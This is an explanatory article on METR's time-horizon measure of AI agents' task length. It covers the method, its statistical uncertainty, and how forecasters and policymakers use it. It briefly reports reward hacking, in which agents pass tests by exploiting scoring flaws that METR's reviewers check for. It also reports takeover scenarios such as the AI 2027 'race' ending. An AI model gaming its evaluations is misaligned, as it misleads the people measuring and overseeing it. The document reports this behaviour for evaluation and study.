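# AI task-horizon trends and other measurements that rival camps accept

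## The disagreements about AI and the measurements both sides cite

People who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how quickly it will improve and how much danger that will bring, but many of them argue from the same chart, produced by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). The chart plots each model's release date against the length of software task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. That length has doubled every few months. METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, which split off from another AI safety organisation in 2023 to give the public independent tests of leading AI models. Private philanthropies provide most of its money, and the big AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash.

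The models in the chart run as AI agents, which take a goal and tools such as a code editor, then work on their own for minutes or hours. According to The Indian Express, techno-optimists have seized on the chart as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to do most of what a skilled person can) is close, while people worried about safety have used it as evidence of coming catastrophe. The test is much narrower than either reading. Its tasks come from programming and AI research, and nobody can use the results to calculate how many jobs will be lost or how likely an AI takeover is.

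### Speed and alignment

Two disputes lie behind these readings, and people often confuse them. One is about how soon AI systems will match or overtake skilled people at most intellectual work. The other is about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. A person can expect machines cleverer than any human by 2028 without worrying about them, while someone who expects them in 2060 may think that humanity will lose control of them.

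In an interview for The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*, Oxford AI safety researcher Fazl Barez rejected the dates in a well-known forecast of superhuman AI. But he said that among experts "nobody really disagrees" that AI could be humanity's last technology if researchers fail to solve alignment. That claim leaves open whether they will fail and when failure would begin to matter. Barez called both the timing and the likelihood open questions.

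AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, complicates these disputes. The worry is that a better model speeds up research, which yields a still better model, and so on, with people contributing less each time. OpenAI calls this recursive self-improvement, which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict such automation could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. People who think alignment is hard have reason to fear this because it leaves less time to solve the problem, while those who think alignment is easy can welcome it. More measurements of speed will not settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept the same measurement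 and react to it differently.

### The camps

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects fast progress and is pessimistic about alignment. It became known for *AI 2027*, a dated scenario of the next few years that drew on trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback. The scenario has two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race", and in the race ending AI wipes out humanity around the start of the 2030s. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

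Those dates have since moved in both directions. At the end of 2025 the group pushed them back, and Kokotajlo spoke of "around 2030". By the following spring, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, a system that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasts use different milestones, so their dates are not directly comparable, but the shifts run to years. The group's pessimism about alignment has not shifted comparably. In the November post, they write that companies are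 "not on track to align" such a system and call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

Even among people who share that pessimism, the dates vary. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warned that others were treating a possibility as the baseline. He had still seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company built it that soon. He also reported a bleaker forecast from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thought AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wanted a pause.

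Alignment optimists accept the fast curve and expect developers to keep control of what they build. To disagree with the AI Futures Project on alignment, an optimist has to claim that developers will probably succeed with the methods and time they will actually have, not just that disaster is avoidable. When the project proposed that the United States and China cooperate on a temporary pause of frontier research, Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reported criticism from accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster and dismiss the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. But the project doesn't believe destruction is inevitable either, since it published a plan for avoiding it. Nor does it object to growth, since the plan foresees an unprecedented economic boom.

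Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reject the timetable on different grounds. Their normal-technology view is that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new tools. How well any one model performs is weak evidence for or against this view. In a heading in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) tell readers who were won over by the disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 that they may not have understood the thesis. In another heading, they write that a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* is hard to find. Slow adoption also makes the alignment dispute somewhat less pressing, since a society that hands over its affairs gradually has more chances to notice and correct mistakes.

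People can stress adoption without being pessimistic about AI. The pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please! responded to a record METR score in 2026 with an essay titled *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. "Speed" can therefore mean how fast models gain abilities or how fast people put those abilities to use. METR's chart measures only the first.

Capability sceptics doubt that AI systems have the abilities attributed to them. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, dismissed *AI 2027* as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he also argued against reading too much into METR's chart. He accepted for the sake of argument that METR had made it carefully, but objected that success half the time is a low bar when unreliability is the main weakness of current systems, and that the tasks cover software development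 rather than intelligence in general. An agent that can finish a 16-hour programming task may still be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

Other sceptics accept fewer of the premises. Gebru and Bender, in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an essay for the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, attribute the alarm of summer 2026 to company hype. They argue that the hacking incidents were basically security failures and that the mathematical breakthroughs were less novel than they looked. They also object to the phrase "runaway model" because it shifts responsibility from the company to its product, and they want to ask what the company did when a system does harm. This objection bears more on alignment than on the speed of AI progress.

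Policymakers have to act before these disagreements are resolved. METR's chart has already reached them, and Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large synthesis of research on AI capabilities and risks. American politicians have so far mostly favored testing and auditing. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that President Trump signed an order in 2026 for a voluntary scheme of evaluations and early government access to frontier models. A 269-page draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan went further and would require frontier developers to retain licensed outside auditors, who would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks are adequate. Such measures appeal to a divided legislature because members can vote for an audit without deciding beforehand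 what the auditor will find, but that does not make them easy to pass. Much of the fight over the draft concerned its three-year block on state laws about AI development, and METR's chart has no bearing on that dispute.

### Why ordinary benchmarks give no long trend

For most of AI's recent history, benchmarks were the only way to measure how fast it was improving. A benchmark is a fixed test with a score, such as a set of mathematics problems or questions about a text. Benchmarks are good for ranking models released around the same time but poor for tracking progress over many years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models come close to full marks soon after a new test appears, so a better model can hardly score higher, a problem called saturation. Researchers then write a harder test, but 60% on the new test has no fixed relation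 to 95% on the old one, so the scores can't be plotted as one continuous trend.

Tracking many benchmarks at once does not solve this problem. Someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed the scores of 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. High scores could also mislead, since by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still, according to the essay, useless for most tasks.

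Benchmark scores have a more basic problem, which would remain even if a test never saturated. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the scores may be only ordinal, meaning they rank models without measuring the distance between them. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 40, 60 and 80. Progress looks steady, but if the questions between 60 and 80 are vastly harder than those between 40 and 60, the second year brought much more progress than the first. If they are near-duplicates, it brought less. Any rescaling that preserves the order fits the ranking equally well, and depending on the rescaling, progress can appear to speed up or slow down. If scores are only ordinal, then, they can't show whether AI is accelerating.

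METR grades each task by how long skilled people take to do it, which puts a two-second job and an eight-hour job on the same scale. GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, had a 50% success rate on tasks of about two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by the AI company Anthropic in early 2025, had the same success rate on tasks of about 50 minutes, 1,500 times as long. No single older benchmark could usefully measure both models. Minutes also have a true zero and equal units, so "twice as long" has a definite meaning, unlike "ten points more" on a benchmark. The scale doesn't show whether a task that takes twice as long is twice as hard.

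The remedy is also temporary, because a suite of tasks can't reliably measure time horizons far beyond its longest task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

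### From a test task to a law

Several steps of reasoning connect an agent fixing a bug in METR's test environment to a government restricting AI. The reasoning starts with a record of which tasks each agent passed and failed. METR fits a curve to these results to estimate each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time (or 80%, in a stricter version). Plotting the horizons against release dates gives a trend, which people usually quote as a doubling time. The next step is the claim that an agent that does well on test tasks will do about as well on real office work. A forecaster then extends the trend to some future year, and a policymaker decides what to do about the forecast.

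*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It added that, if the results generalised to real software work, the trend would produce AI systems able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 10,000 minutes, which is 200 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 50 minutes. Reaching it would take about 7.6 doublings, or about 53 months at seven months per doubling. At four months per doubling, which is closer to more recent estimates, it would take about 31 months.

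Many readers took the result as a prediction of AGI within five years. They left out the condition that the result apply to real work, and they extended a claim about "many software tasks" to nearly all jobs. Second Thoughts concluded that the same study provides little evidence about AGI, apart from some evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

People who distrust the conclusion object to different steps in the argument. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to the first, since he thinks the tasks are unrealistic and the human timings unsound. Marcus sets such objections aside and disputes the use of a 50% success rate to define the fitted horizon. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls METR's staff competent and honest but denies that their horizons match what agents achieve on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. METR had been cautious about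 that step from the beginning, writing in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that it was "unclear how this corresponds to real-world impact". Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points to workplace conditions that tests leave out, such as goals that change midway and colleagues who cannot agree on whether the work was good.

In August 2026, the forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead listed "huge weaknesses" in their own method of forecasting from horizons (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need in order to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether horizon growth is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the answer can change the forecast a great deal.

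What makes a measurement acceptable to people who dislike the conclusions others draw from it? And once they accept it, do their expectations move closer together, or does the argument only move to a later step? The views of METR's own staff, who know the data especially well, suggest that shared data may not be enough to bring expectations together. When a reporter asked them in 2026 how likely runaway self-improvement was to begin that year, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%.

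## How METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete

METR estimates a time horizon by giving the same tasks to people and AI agents. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and their METR colleagues described the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR has since changed the tasks more than the method.

### The tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sets. The shortest are the 66 single-step tasks in SWAA (software atomic actions), which take a person one to 30 seconds. One task is to pick the shell script from four files: run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. This takes a person about three seconds. METR wrote this set to measure models from before 2023, which could not do most of the longer tasks.

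HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks, ranging from one minute to 30 hours long. One of the shortest is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from example files how data is converted from one format to another, then write a script that does the same. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor, while keeping all its functions.

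The third set, RE-Bench, has seven problems in machine-learning research engineering, each rated at eight hours. In one, the agent gets a script that fine-tunes a language model and has to make the script run as fast as possible without changing what it does.

According to METR's researchers, a ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, such as configuring a common package. They describe tasks of about an hour as the shortest that someone might pay for as a standalone project, and eight-hour tasks as valuable pieces of software work.

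Every task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one and finish in an hour. Its example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the previous ones can understand.

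### Timing the people

For the original suite, METR collected more than 800 timed attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours. These baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asked them to finish as quickly as they could.

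People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA items, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench. METR uses only the successful attempts to set a task's length. That could make hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest may be the ones who gave up. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data to account for failed attempts and finds that horizons rise by 28–47%, but the doubling time changes by less than 10%.

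METR averages the times from successful attempts with a geometric mean, multiplying n times together and taking the nth root. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. The geometric mean treats "twice as long" and "half as long" as equal deviations, which suits a chart where each step up the axis is a doubling. It also gives one very slow person less influence than the ordinary average does. METR had no usable human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated them.

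The baseliners were skilled but new to the particular code. To measure how much this matters, METR gave outside contractors real issues from its own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. A two-hour task on METR's scale is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, though someone who knows the project might do it in ten minutes.

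### Running and scoring the agents

A language model on its own only produces text. METR turns it into an agent by adding a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands and edit files, and feeds the results back to it so it can choose its next step. METR first tests the model and scaffold on a small set of practice tasks and fixes spurious failures. In the real test, each agent attempts each task several times (about eight in the 2025 paper, six in the later procedure). A run ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process.

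The roughly 1,000 runs for one model could in theory be finished in a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the test infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check the results. They mainly look for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score.

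METR counts each run as a pass or a fail. Some tasks have only those two outcomes, but others give a score on a continuous scale, such as how much faster a program became, and for these METR sets a passing threshold. In HCAST, the threshold is the target score that the human baseliners were trying to reach. In RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, so an agent passes if it matches a specialist's typical day of work.

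The researchers also read some of the failed runs. In 12 of 31 failures by a November 2023 version of GPT-4, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. o1, a "reasoning" model that OpenAI released about a year later, did this in only 2 of 32 failures. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The two sets of failures aren't quite comparable, since o1 passed more tasks and its remaining failures came from harder ones. Still, the newer agent's longer horizon seems to come partly from being better at recovering from its mistakes.

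### From passes and failures to a time horizon

For each model, METR now has a success rate on every task and a human time for every task. Success rates fall as human times rise, though with a lot of scatter. METR fits a logistic curve to these results, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The formula is

success probability = logistic(b × (log₂ of the model's horizon − log₂ of human time))

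where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The difference between the two logarithms is the number of doublings that separate the task from the model's horizon. If the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the difference is zero and the formula gives 50%. The number b sets how steeply success falls with each further doubling. METR chooses the horizon and the b that best fit the model's results. Some tasks are close variants of one another, so METR gives each task less weight the more relatives it has: in a family of four, each task counts half as much as a task with no relatives.

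Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and b is 0.6. The formula then gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Distance from the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 2.3 doublings shorter | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 1 doubling shorter | 65% |
| 1 hour | none | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 doubling longer | 35% |
| 4 hours | 2 doublings longer | 23% |
| 8 hours | 3 doublings longer | 14% |

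The 80% horizon is the task length at which the formula equals 0.8. The logistic function reaches 0.8 when x is about 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. Halving 60 minutes 2.31 times leaves about 12 minutes. So the same model has a horizon of an hour at 50% reliability and about 12 minutes at 80%.

The ratio between the two horizons depends only on b. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so 0.6 is a realistic value for b. The gap can be much wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, nearly 11 times shorter, which implies that b is only about 0.4. The model's 50% horizon set a record, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

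Readers who think a 50% success rate is too low, as Marcus does, can use the 80% figures instead. This lowers every model's horizon but hardly changes the speed of progress. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. At that rate, if the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, it reaches any given length about 16 months later. METR does not directly measure a 99% horizon. Doing so would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could determine the result.

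The 50% is a success rate across tasks of a given length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have even odds on each two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. METR looked at its results on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long and found that it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest. A task's difficulty for an AI evidently depends on much more than how long the task takes a human.

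The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Over most of the range it rises steadily, much as METR assumes. But it hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for an AI than a two-minute one. By this analysis, it is much easier for a model to go from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

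According to Lee, GPT-4 could do tasks of about four minutes and o1 could do tasks of about 40 minutes. Most of the growth between them therefore fell within Fithian's flat stretch and may overstate how much the models improved. The flat stretch does not explain the growth since then, from 40 minutes to many hours.

### Horizons and unattended work

The hours in a "time horizon" are the time a person would need for a task, and they measure how hard the task is. The name leads many people to think they are the length of time an AI can work on its own. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An agent working at four times human speed would finish a task that takes a person two hours in half an hour. METR does not publish the agents' own times because they vary greatly with the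 setup and with the company that runs the model.

An agent that does useful work for three days does not necessarily have a three-day horizon. It may be doing a series of short tasks, such as sorting a million documents one after another. Nor does an eight-hour horizon mean that an agent can take over an employee's working day. The employee already knows the project and the people involved, and much of the day's work has no automatic score.

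### From horizons to a doubling time

METR plots each model's horizon against the date its developer announced it. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. METR fits this line by ordinary linear regression of the logarithm of the horizon on the announcement date. The slope is the number of doublings per day, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time. For models from 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months.

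Two models are enough for a rough estimate of the doubling time. In METR's January 2026 estimates, GPT-4 (released in March 2023) had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) had a horizon of 214 minutes. That is a 61-fold increase, or 5.9 doublings, in the 877 days between releases, which works out to about 148 days per doubling. METR's fitted line for the models released since 2023 gives 131 days.

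The two answers differ because the rough calculation ignores every model between the two endpoints. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, barely longer than the March version's. Starting from the November version instead gives a doubling time of 109 days. The choice of endpoints can therefore make progress look a good deal faster or slower, while a regression line depends much less on any one model.

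METR compared an exponential curve for the 2019–2025 models with a straight line, in which the horizon grows by the same number of minutes each year, and with hyperbolic growth, in which the doublings come faster and faster until the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The exponential fitted much better than either. METR did not adopt an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. These comparisons support the exponential as a description of those years, but they don't rule out that growth will level off later.

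### From seven months to 3.6

The 2025 paper already contained hints that the newest models' horizons were doubling faster than every seven months. OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, was clearly above the long-run trend line, and the researchers wrote that the trend might have sped up since 2024.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the suite to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute, but the move had a relatively small effect on the results.

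METR re-tested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, all released in 2023 or later. To extend the trend back to 2019, it combined the new estimates with its old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at seven months. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the change in tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5.

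Newer models soon made the new suite too easy as well. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as ones it passes. When METR released the suite, it acknowledged that relatively few of the tasks were beyond the latest models and said it was working on adding more long ones. The next month it added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart at about 12 hours, twice the previous record, though with a very wide margin of error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff wrote that agents were unlikely to still be failing half of 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, and doubted that METR could create enough new tasks of a similar kind to measure the models of late 2026. Agents had already done some very well-specified jobs, such as writing a web browser, that would take a person weeks or months.

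METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, changed the mix of tasks in response to this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. The models did worse on the added tasks that called for judgment than on coding. A human baseline for a week-long task requires a skilled person to spend a week on it, and METR would want several people for each task. As tasks get longer, the human times are therefore likely to rely more on expert opinion and less on timed attempts.

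The exponential trend continued in coding. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The two figures fit the earlier data reasonably well. If a working week means a horizon of 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 3.5 doublings above GPT-5's 214 minutes. The two models came out almost 13 months apart, which gives 3.7 months per doubling. This is only a rough check, since the two horizons come from different task suites.

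| Measurement | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, 170 tasks | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks | since 2019, with old estimates for the earliest models | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update, longer tasks added | up to GPT-6 Astra | about 3.6 months (110 days), as reported | 10 times |

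Small differences in doubling time become large over a year, as the last column shows. The table also makes it harder to claim that progress is simply accelerating. The original chart showed a doubling every seven months. Faisal and Newsroom America both say it was every four months, which is closer to the January 2026 fit for models released since 2023 and would make the new figure of 3.6 months a slight speed-up. But the new figure is slower than the fit for models released since 2024, which was 89 days, or just under three months. Showing that progress has sped up or slowed down since January requires comparing the same range of release dates on the same tasks.

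## How precise the time-horizon trend is

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each time horizon, and for the best models the interval is wide. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the 2025 paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that he had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The error in the trend can still be small, because the trend covers horizons from seconds to many hours.

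### Confidence intervals and saturation

METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular sample. A program builds a new suite from the existing one by randomly drawing families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then the agent's attempts at each task. Some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. The program then refits the curve and records the horizon. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. For Opus 4.5, 2.5% of the draws, those that happened to include many hard tasks, gave a horizon below 1 hour 49 minutes.

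A sample with many hard tasks lowers every model's horizon, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Even so, Kwa writes in a METR note that there is little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. METR's program also treats each task's human time as correct and assumes that success falls along a logistic curve, and the interval doesn't reflect errors in either assumption.

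Historically, the intervals around time-horizon estimates reached about a factor of two in each direction. They widened as models began to solve the longest tasks in the suite. Lee gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit is much farther from the estimate because the model failed few tasks, so there is little evidence against a much longer horizon, while the many tasks it passed are evidence against a short one. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the result from the 14.5 hours he remembered to something like 8 or 20.

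The suite never had many long tasks. In 2025, when the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, only 14 tasks fell in that range, according to the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot*. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the enlarged 2026 suite are 16 hours or longer. The shortage was partly deliberate. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors explained that the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because building tasks and timing people on them was very expensive. A small suite was enough to establish a trend over six years, but is much less suited to ranking models released a few months apart.

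### What changing the tasks did

When METR revised the suite in January 2026, it remeasured some models. The table shows how much their 50% horizons changed.

| Model | Original suite | Revised suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
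| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

On the revised suite, the oldest models' estimated horizons fell and the newer models' rose, which made the trend steeper. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the March 2023 GPT-4 on the original suite, or a doubling every 188 days, compared with every 148 days on the revised suite. For models released since 2024, remeasuring the same models cut METR's fitted doubling time from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth from tenfold to 17-fold a year.

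METR points out that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. This supports the estimates less than it seems to, because the intervals describe what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the original 170 tasks stayed in the suite, many of them unchanged. The new estimate for the November 2023 GPT-4 also fell below its old interval's lower limit of 4.0 minutes. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The revision did make the newest estimates more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

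Repeating the test can also change a result. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with METR's old testing software and 164 minutes with the new. METR compared the scores task by task and found no statistically significant difference for this model, so the increase of about a third could be due to chance.

### The March 2026 correction

Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in how METR's curve-fitting program penalized steep slopes made all the curves slightly too shallow. Such programs often include this kind of penalty, called regularization, to stop the fit from following random variation too closely. For a strong model, which passes nearly all the short tasks, a shallow curve can fit those passes only if its midpoint lies at a longer task length, so the horizon came out too long. For a weak model, which fails nearly all the long tasks, the mistake made the horizon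 too short. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

In a research note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry checked how other reasonable choices would affect the results. He found that the logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. Agents occasionally fail a trivial task, a failure that the curve gives almost no probability, so the fit becomes shallower to accommodate it. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

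| Treatment of the Claude Opus 4.6 data | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Using only private tasks, whose instructions and solutions are not public, usually changes a model's 50% horizon by 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 passed 86–100% of its attempts on four of them, while Opus 4.5 had passed between none and half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems. Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply unusually good at optimisation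 problems, and that a handful of tasks can change the result substantially.

The noise adjustment accounts for errors in the human times. Barry's METR note estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' time estimates fall within a factor of four. A task may rank among the longest in the suite only because its recorded time was too high, so the lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated on average. Barry's adjustment lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, but he could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

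Most of the choices he tried lower the newest models' 50% horizons, but the results generally stay within METR's wide intervals. He thinks task selection is a bigger source of uncertainty than the way METR analyses the tasks.

### Equal multiples and unequal steps

METR's chart also gives each doubling of human time the same height. In an October 2026 reanalysis, Drew Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each doubling makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate both how hard each question is and how able each student is. They estimated each task's difficulty from the AIs' passes and failures, then related it to human time with a spline, a flexible curve, instead of METR's straight line. They found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans two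 minutes and tasks that take 30.

The spline predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a logistic baseline did on all 12 measures, though for most individual AIs the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The horizon estimates changed most for six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. A rise from 4 minutes to 15 looks like almost two doublings on the chart, but it adds little to an AI's chance of passing a task, whatever its length. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

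Nguyen and Fithian also gave each AI a single ability score. After rescaling, these scores account for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of rising ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong. They say they do not challenge the exponential growth, but they see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising steadily with human time beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

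### Constant and falling failure rates

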